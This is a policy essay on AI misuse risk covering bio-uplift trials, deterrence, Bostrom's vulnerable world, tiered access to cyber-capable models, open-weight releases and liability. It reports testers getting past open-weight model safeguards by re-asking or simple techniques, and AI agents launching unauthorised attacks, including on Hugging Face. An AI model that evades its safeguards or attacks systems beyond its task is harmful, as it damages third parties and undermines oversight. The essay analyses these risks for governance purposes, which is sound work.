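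So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because they planned it only after the trial.

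If those ratios applied to the ten attackers in the invented example, the results would be as follows.

| Effect of the tool | Each attacker's chance | Expected attacks | Chance of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1.4 times (the trial's estimate) | 0.14% | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| 2.6 times (top of the trial's interval) | 0.26% | 0.026 | 2.6% |
| 20 times (the invented example) | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |

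On this evidence, a twentyfold increase looks far too high for the models of 2025. But an attack takes many steps, and small improvements could multiply. If a tool made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole plan would be about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of this. Its participants were only an estimated 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks with the tool, though that estimate is very uncertain too. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

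The models performed much better on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

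This is probably partly because laboratory work requires manual skill that takes practice. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices could not recognise the models' mistakes, which included wrong genetic sequences. If so, a would-be attacker, like an honest user whose tool outperforms her, can't check the tool's work. He has to trust it unchecked, which becomes less risky for him as models improve.

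Earlier trials had mixed results. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a randomised study published in 2024 compared 15 teams and found no significant benefit from AI. A later trial reported that participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4, but reported no test of statistical significance.

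The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a newer trial in which 20 novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Half used an early version of Reflection's model Beam, and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but that conclusion is too strong because the groups were tiny and nobody worked without AI. One participant also did much better than the rest, and with millions of users, such exceptions matter more than the median.

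Computer crime requires no manual skill, so AI can supply a larger share of the expertise. When Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, it carried out every step itself, and a person with no knowledge of hacking could have set the goal.

### When punishment deters

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compares two ways the law can reduce accidents, by making people pay for harm afterwards or by imposing safety rules beforehand. He thinks the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

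Suppose a careless user could cause $100 million of damage, but owns only $50,000 and has a one in five chance of being identified. He can expect to pay $10,000, a ten-thousandth of the harm. He would therefore save money by skipping a precaution costing $20,000, even if it were certain to prevent the damage. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof". Safety rules are also imperfect, because regulators often know less than the people they regulate. A companion paper by Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that combining liability with regulation can therefore be better than relying on either alone. Making the developer liable too would help cover the damage, since a large company can pay far more than most of its customers.

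Shavell's papers are about accidents, but the same weaknesses affect the punishment of deliberate harm. Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if they expect to be caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. A tool that helps offenders hide may therefore weaken deterrence more than shorter sentences would.

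Even a huge investigation can fail to bring anyone to trial. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, and five people died. The FBI investigated for nearly seven years. Prosecutors were preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army, when he killed himself in July 2008. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone, though some scientists still doubt the evidence proved it.

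Other attackers plan to die, so the threat of prison means little to them. Punishment also cannot keep increasing with the harm. Someone planning three murders can already expect a life sentence, and would face much the same for three thousand. No court can compensate the dead, and after a large enough disaster there would not be enough money to compensate the survivors either.

Most people who misuse tools have something to lose. A fraudster wants to spend what he steals, so the threat of losing his money and freedom gives him a reason to stop, provided the police can find him. Companies have assets and reputations to protect. The law can also sometimes act before anyone is harmed, and Anderljung and Hazell point out that an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder. But the police have to notice the attempt first. They often learn of plots from people who were asked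 to help, and someone who relies on an AI agent may not need to ask anyone.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. In reality they need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states have them. Bostrom thinks this difficulty was luck. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

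His first premise is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain the ability to cause such devastation. He counts a disaster as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts the world's economic output by more than half for over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that this premise is false, though he does not claim to know that it is true. It is the hardest premise to assess, because nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and we can't infer much from that when a single one would be enough to cause devastation.

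Bostrom also assumes that we cannot un-invent a technology. If physicists had discovered a bomb that was easy to make, they could have kept it secret only by persuading other physicists to stop looking, and they would have had to explain why. Even a successful ban in one country would not have stopped scientists elsewhere from making the same discovery.

Next, Bostrom argues that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. Aum Shinrikyo makes this premise easy to believe. Reducing the number of such people may achieve less than we would hope. In the example with ten attackers, stopping five of them halves the expected number of attacks. But we don't know how destructive a new technology will be, and if one attacker can kill billions, stopping five of the ten hardly matters. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic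 residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

The last premise is that governments can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly everyone who prepares an attack, and can't reliably cooperate on problems that affect their own security. Bostrom calls this situation, together with the wide range of human motives, the "semi-anarchic default condition". If it continues after somebody draws a black ball, devastation is extremely likely. He concludes that a general ability to prevent such devastation would need much stronger policing within countries and cooperation between them.

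To show what such policing could involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if the wearer does something suspicious. He sets most of the objections aside but stresses that they are important. The most serious is that a government able to stop every secret plot could also stop every opposition movement, and might never lose power. That could be a disaster comparable to the one the surveillance was meant to prevent. The people running the system could also be dangerous. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker in 2001 worked inside a secure government laboratory.

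Bostrom also discusses milder measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories. Another is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make their own. These measures would not stop every black ball, but they seem much easier to justify than cameras around everyone's necks, because they restrict only the few people who handle something dangerous.

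Another objection is that progress also helps defenders. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes cheap enough, and he wants governments and scientists to develop protective technologies first. The disagreement is therefore about whether defence can keep up, which varies between technologies. A software company can fix a flaw and protect every customer who installs the update. A new vaccine takes months to develop and make, and people have to agree to take it. There is no comparable protection against a nuclear explosion. AI that finds security flaws therefore looks less like a black ball than AI that could help someone create a pathogen, although the evidence that AI can do these things is much stronger for security flaws than for pathogens.

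### Blocking misuse and blocking use

Restricting a tool nearly always gets in the way of good uses too, which Anderljung and Hazell call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They propose to estimate it by multiplying two ratios. The *value ratio* is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the good uses. The *targetedness ratio* compares how strongly the restriction affects each. It is the share of misuses caught divided by the share of good uses caught by mistake, multiplied by the ratio of the restriction's effect on a caught misuse to its effect on a caught good use. If the product of the value and targetedness ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the benefit it destroys.

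Suppose a filter completely blocks 90% of misusers but also mistakenly blocks 1% of good users, each of whom loses $100 of benefit. The table applies this filter to two kinds of misuse among 10 million users. For mass harm, suppose there are ten attackers, each with a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage.

| | Mass harm | Small scams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of misusers | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm from each | $200 million | $5,000 |
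| Harm prevented | $1.8 billion | $4.5 million |
| Benefit lost by about 100,000 good users | $10 million | $10 million |
| Value ratio × targetedness ratio | 180 | 0.45 |

The filter is clearly worth having against mass harm, although more than 99.9% of the people it blocks are innocent. It does more harm than good against the scams, which the police and the banks should deal with instead. Anderljung and Hazell reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They think restrictions on capabilities make sense when the possible harm is large, later measures won't work well enough, and the restrictions can target the misuse.

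The calculation overstates the filter's value in two ways. A determined attacker will rephrase his question until something gets through, so the filter may stop far fewer than 90% of the attackers who matter most. It also disproportionately blocks good users whose work involves questions that look dangerous. A virologist or a security engineer asks such questions much more often than a novelist does, and may lose far more than $100 when the model refuses to answer.

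Restrictions on something other than the AI model can be easier to target at misuse. Anderljung and Hazell recommend, for instance, that custom chemical manufacturers screen their orders, because a plan for a poison does no harm until somebody makes the poison. This approach helps much less with cybercrime, where the attacker needs little more than a computer.

### Tiered access to cyber abilities

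AI companies have tried to improve the trade-off by checking the customer as well as the request. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than to the public. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

OpenAI set different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's September launch announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and a programme called Daybreak will give more people access with looser safeguards. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

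Tiered access can be better targeted than a filter. If someone asks for help breaking into a bank's network, a filter can't reliably distinguish the bank's own security team from a criminal, because it has only the request to go on. A company that has checked the bank's identity can let the bank's security team attack the bank's own systems and refuse everyone else. It can also keep records, which make misusers easier to identify and punishment a better deterrent.

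But somebody can steal a trusted customer's account, or a trusted employee can turn out to be dishonest. Tiers also do little about harm that no user ordered. Even when an honest security team is using it, the less restricted version of Astra could launch the kind of unauthorised attack that AISI saw in simulations, but on a real network. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, which would be in the top tier of any scheme.

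### The defenders' case for wide access

Many people who defend computer systems would never qualify for the top tier. A small hospital may have two people looking after all its computers, and volunteers maintain some of the world's most widely used software in their spare time. In December 2021, companies around the world rushed to fix a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that volunteers maintain. A security researcher at Alibaba had reported the flaw to them. A scheme that admits only large American companies could exclude both the volunteers and the researcher.

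Defenders also have some advantages when both sides have the same tool. They have their own source code and can search it for flaws before they release a program, while an attacker usually has to wait until afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell raise the possibility that defenders could eventually remove all the flaws from a program, if flawless code is possible. They also warn that keeping academics away from the best models makes it harder for society to learn what those models can do.

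People had a similar argument in 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published SATAN, a free program that searched networks for weaknesses experts already knew about. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins, which did not happen, and scanning one's own network is now ordinary practice. This is encouraging, but unlike SATAN, a model that finds new weaknesses gives attackers information they could not have looked up.

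Defenders also have to install the fixes. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax did not install it on one of its systems. In May attackers got in through the flaw and took the personal data of about 147 million people. Equifax did not need a better tool for finding flaws, and wide access to one would probably have helped the attackers more than Equifax.

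The case for wide access therefore seems strongest after maintainers of important software have had time to find and fix the worst flaws and their customers have had time to install the updates. The case is weaker for help with dangerous pathogens, where a fix takes much longer and fewer people have a good reason to ask. Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers can download an open-weight model that does the same work, so a company that restricts access for too long may mostly be keeping the tool from people who obey its rules.

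## Why some capabilities are hard to withdraw once built

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with some of the same skills, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai cannot withdraw the copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's computers, whereas Anthropic can still switch Mythos Preview off.

### Collingridge's dilemma

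*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, gives the best-known account of how people lose control of technologies. While a technology is new, people can still change it or give it up, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

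Leaded petrol seems to have been hard to withdraw once it was in wide use. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. By the 1970s, when researchers had good evidence that the lead was harming children's brains, most of the world's cars and refineries depended on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised keeping several options open and preferring technologies that come in many small units. A town can replace one of its ten small generators if it turns out badly, but will find reasons to keep a huge power station on which it has spent everything. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma much more often than they discuss these remedies.

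Leaded petrol also reveals a weakness in the dilemma. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924, and doctors warned about it at the time. Robert Kehoe, whose research the industry paid for, was the leading authority on lead for decades, and Genus and Stirling note that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. People were ignorant partly because the companies selling lead influenced the research so heavily. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) similarly objects, in general terms, that Collingridge identifies a problem of timing without explaining its cause.

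The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the dilemma is real but that societies have often escaped it. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, so people can predict that a new engine's exhaust will pollute the air without decades of experience with it. Control can also succeed late, as it did when governments made carmakers clean up exhaust after millions of dirty cars were already on the road.

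Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's main examples. Parson replies that its safety record is far better than people feared in the 1970s, because there are few plants, competent organisations run them, and engineers build in several layers of protection. He admits that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters. Caution also has drawbacks, and *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate can be irresponsible.

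Collingridge described technologies that are hard to give up because so many people depend on them, as they did on leaded petrol. But a government willing to pay for the change could ban leaded petrol, and drivers would soon burn what was left. GLM-5.3 posed a different problem, because no government could have got it back even on the day after Z.ai released it, when hardly anyone depended on it.

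### What makes a capability containable

A capability is easier to contain if it requires a scarce material and facilities that are hard to hide, because governments can then see who is trying to get it. It spreads more slowly if each copy is expensive. A few holders can reach an agreement more easily than thousands can, especially if the capability is worth little to them in war or trade.

A company that can switch to a safer substitute has less reason to fight a ban on a dangerous chemical. But banning a weapon achieves little if an attacker can switch to an equally good one.

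| | Nuclear weapons | Smallpox virus | Leaked hacking tool | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | The virus, until scientists could build similar ones from DNA | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Visible facilities | Enrichment plants and reactors | Laboratories that look like many others | None | Large data centres for training |
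| Cost of another copy | Very high | Low for a laboratory that has the virus | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Holders | Nine states | Two known laboratories | Anyone who kept the file | Anyone who downloaded it |
| Value to holders | Very high in war and diplomacy | Low, except for research | High until targets install the fix | High in business, and growing in war |
| Substitutes | Few | A milder virus serves for the vaccine | Other flaws | Closed models, usually at a higher price |

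### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working.

Baruch had adapted an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added a provision that no country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It was also building its own bomb, with help from spies in the American project, and tested it in August 1949.

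*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this history that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy can do harm. The 1946 plan failed because the bomb was too valuable and neither side trusted the other to go first, even though conditions were in some ways unusually good. Only one country had the bomb, the material was scarce, and the world had just seen two cities destroyed. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may give no such demonstration before people try to govern them.

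Efforts to limit how many countries have nuclear weapons have gone much better. In 1963 John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Kennedy was describing what could happen if diplomacy failed, and diplomacy is part of the reason there are fewer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors track their nuclear material.

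Nuclear inspectors concentrate on material because they can't control knowledge. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a design that experts thought would probably work, but they had no way to make the fuel for it. Enriching uranium takes a large industrial plant, and producing plutonium takes a reactor and another plant to separate it.

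The scarcity of fissile material only partly explains why nuclear weapons have not spread further. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan had the industry to make progress towards a bomb but gave up their programmes, partly because they relied on American protection or feared American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But a government that wants the weapon badly enough can still get it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, even though other governments knew where its reactor was.

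Countries that keep their weapons can still limit who can use them. In 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were held by allied forces. Without the right code, a soldier who seized a warhead could not set it off. But the locks help only if the people in charge want them to work. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this.

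### Smallpox and published sequences

Smallpox was a good candidate for withdrawal because it infects only humans. Once vaccination had stopped its spread, the virus survived only in laboratories. In 1978 it escaped from one in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked upstairs. After her death, more laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to the collections that remain in the United States and Russia.

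Giving up the smallpox virus was also fairly easy. Nobody was selling it, and the vaccine uses a milder related virus, so a country could protect its people without keeping smallpox. But the last two governments that hold stocks have repeatedly postponed destroying them, and they say scientists need them to develop treatments and better vaccines. Each may also be reluctant to destroy its samples while the other still has some.

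Destroying the remaining laboratory stocks of smallpox would no longer remove the danger. In the early 1990s scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, partly so that they could destroy the virus without losing what they could learn from it. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, using DNA ordered from a company. A sequence is much easier to copy than a virus in a freezer, so controls have had to shift from samples to the people and companies that turn sequences into DNA. The World Health Organization, for example, allows only the two laboratories that officially store smallpox to hold more than a fifth of its genome.

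In 2009 several companies that make DNA to order formed a consortium whose members compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Checking orders is a sensible form of control because a few companies make much of the DNA that laboratories order. But most countries do not require the checks by law, and a customer whom one company refuses may find another that does not check. Machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory could also weaken the system unless their manufacturers build in similar checks.

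### A stolen exploit

For several years, the US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. Somebody obtained the agency's hacking tool, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June another attack, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at about $10 billion.

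The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. It has charged several men, but none has stood trial. Whether the NSA was right to keep the flaw secret for so long is a separate question from the attackers' guilt.

The NSA had probably lost all control over the tool before most people knew it existed. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft published a fix in March, two months before WannaCry. The fix protected computers from WannaCry, but NotPetya could also spread in other ways, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on its network.

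People therefore can't withdraw a hacking tool, but they can make it useless by repairing its targets. This works only if repairs spread faster than attacks, and AI may be making that harder. Fixing a flaw in public source code can reveal where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each.

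### Open-weight models

A leaked hacking tool exploits a particular flaw, which an update can fix. An AI model that finds new flaws stays useful to an attacker after each fix. Once the model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, the developer can't revoke the attacker's access to it.

Z.ai seems to have taken this seriously with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It kept the weights private because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

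GLM-5.3's developer released the model's weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. The model's trained refusals come with it, but more training can usually remove them, and an attacker may not even need to retrain it. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

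Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many people at such companies are sincere about safety but that cheap open models also threaten their business. AISI, which has no products to sell, reports similar problems. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again.

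### How long the delay lasts

Researchers have measured in several ways how long closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones.

| Who measured it | What they measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
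| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber ability through most of 2025, so on its tests the gap narrowed. Barry's October figure, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch and AISI use different tests. But it casts some doubt on Anthropic's claim that models similar to Mythos Preview have arrived. GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Mythos Preview, so if it is six or seven months behind, it has not quite caught up. Z.ai's own figures, as KIberblick reports them, also suggest GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

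A few months is a short time for defenders, because some install fixes slowly. The delay could shrink or grow, and AISI warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since users can remove safeguards, developers can try to keep a model from ever learning the most dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this by removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters). The model did about as well as before on other subjects. It also still had not learned the removed material after the researchers trained it on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand.

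This is probably the best protection available for open-weight models, but a model could still use dangerous information if somebody gave it the documents along with a question. A determined group with enough money and data could presumably teach it the missing information. It also isn't clear whether the method works as well for much larger models, which might be able to infer that information.

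Knowledge of hacking is harder to filter out of a model than knowledge of biology. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing much about biological viruses, but a programmer who understands how software fails already knows a lot of what a hacker needs. Removing that knowledge would make the model worse at writing secure programs and repairing insecure ones.

### The case for openness

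People who favour open models value the permanence that worries critics. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer can't change the model or take it away. The Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic suggests that even very powerful customers dislike depending on a supplier's terms. Researchers also need access to the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's.

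Open models tend to be cheap because any company with servers can offer them, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. Attackers also benefit from the lower prices. On AISI's simulated corporate network, a full run cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models.

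Defenders already use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods within a week as a criminal group can.

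Publishing most models seems clearly worthwhile, because they add little to what an attacker can already do. The difficult decisions concern the few that could cause damage defenders can't prevent or repair in time. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish more models, but only after independent evaluations of the risks. That is the right order, because an evaluation done after release can only help people prepare for the risks.

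### Where restraint worked

In 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease, although nobody had evidence that this had happened. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They recommended resuming most of the experiments under safety rules that matched the risk and postponing the most dangerous ones. The rules included using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

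Berg and his colleagues acted before anyone was hurt, which should be very difficult according to Collingridge's dilemma. Parson explains that few people were doing this research, most of them knew one another, and they depended on public funding. The American government then turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants. There was also little money in genetic engineering yet, so a pause did not mean losing a market.

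The feared disaster did not happen, and governments later relaxed the rules. The scientists may have judged the risk well, or there may never have been much risk. Parson adds the uncomfortable possibility that they were lucky. The pause allowed time to learn more, but it never withdrew genetic engineering, which then spread widely.

The ban on biological weapons held less well. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, partly because the weapons were unreliable and it already had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian leader admitted the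 truth until President Boris Yeltsin did in 1992.

The Soviet government could hide its biological weapons programme because much of it looked like ordinary medical research and the treaty banning such weapons had no inspectors. The ban worked best on governments that did not much want the weapons. Still, most countries have never built any. The Soviet programme had to stay secret because the treaty had made the weapons shameful as well as illegal.

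Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals was a more impressive success, because they were already widely used when their danger was discovered. Companies had put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. But in 1987, two years after British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. They later tightened the agreement and have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

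A limited number of factories made CFCs, and chemical companies had less to lose from a ban because they could sell the replacements. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Chemists still know how to make CFCs, but people mostly stopped wanting them.

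### Computing power as the scarce input

Training a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most advanced of its day, also takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are scarce. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips. The data centres that hold them are huge and use as much electricity as a city. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can therefore detect, measure and restrict computing power much more easily than data or ideas.

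The development of new frontier models is easier to control than the use of published ones. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) concludes that governments should stop frontier development instead of banning open weights. danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that the main danger is AI that improves itself, which takes far more computing power than most users of open models have. The argument is reasonable if the worst dangers come from models not yet built, but stopping frontier development would do little about attacks with models that people have already downloaded.

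Chips are also a weaker bottleneck than uranium. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the computing power needed would fall to a sixty-fourth, and a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million, even if chips got no cheaper. Nobody has found a way to reduce the uranium needed for a nuclear bomb by that much. Epoch also reported in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

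The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but it has changed the rules several times and smugglers have evaded them. Chinese companies have still produced open-weight models that trail American ones by only a few months, though the gap might be smaller without the restrictions.

Computing power still limits the scale of misuse after it has stopped limiting who has a model. Someone with a stolen or downloaded model needs computers to run it, and KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. That won't stop a criminal who can rent a server, but he would struggle to match the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI ran at once in July, and cloud companies could notice a customer who tried.

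Frontier AI differs from CFCs most in its value. Companies have no safer product they could cheaply replace it with, except perhaps the narrower tools that Suleyman and Aguirre recommend, and governments want it for their armies as well as their economies. But only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and a company that keeps its weights private can still withdraw a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and has paused training when it needed more time for safety.

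One company's restraint achieves little if another builds the same thing a few months later, so a lasting pause would need an agreement that each side can check. Checking looks easier for frontier AI than it was for biological weapons. Inspectors could spot a new data centre from the air and ask what its chips were doing, whereas the Soviet weapons laboratories could pass for medical ones. Inspectors would still have to distinguish the training of a forbidden model from ordinary business on the same chips. Governments would also have to let them in, and Baruch's plan failed over that requirement.

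## How the law divides responsibility between users and makers

Existing AI systems will sometimes harm people, and courts will have to decide who pays. Most of these cases fall under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people compensate others for harm. A court can find the user, the deployer and the developer all liable for the same damage, and in many places the victim can then collect from whichever of them can pay.

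### The wholesaler's claim

Suppose the café owner's agent corrupts the wholesaler's order records while looking for cheap coffee beans, and the wholesaler loses $200,000. The wholesaler could sue the café owner, the developer or both.

The most obvious claim is negligence. The wholesaler has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and that the failure caused the loss. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Under this formula, people are careless if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

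Suppose a million small businesses use the agent and it causes five losses like this one every year. The expected harm from each user is $1 a year (5 ÷ 1,000,000 × $200,000), so no court would expect the café owner to spend an hour a day reading her agent's log. But the expected harm from all users together is $1 million a year, so the developer is careless if it leaves out a check that would prevent these losses for $300,000. If the office manager raised her own risk to one in 200 by switching off the approval prompts, the expected harm would be $1,000 a year, which may well be more than the time she saved was worth.

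Courts rarely have such figures, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that a plaintiff would struggle even to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model, since developers themselves cannot verify that a model will behave.

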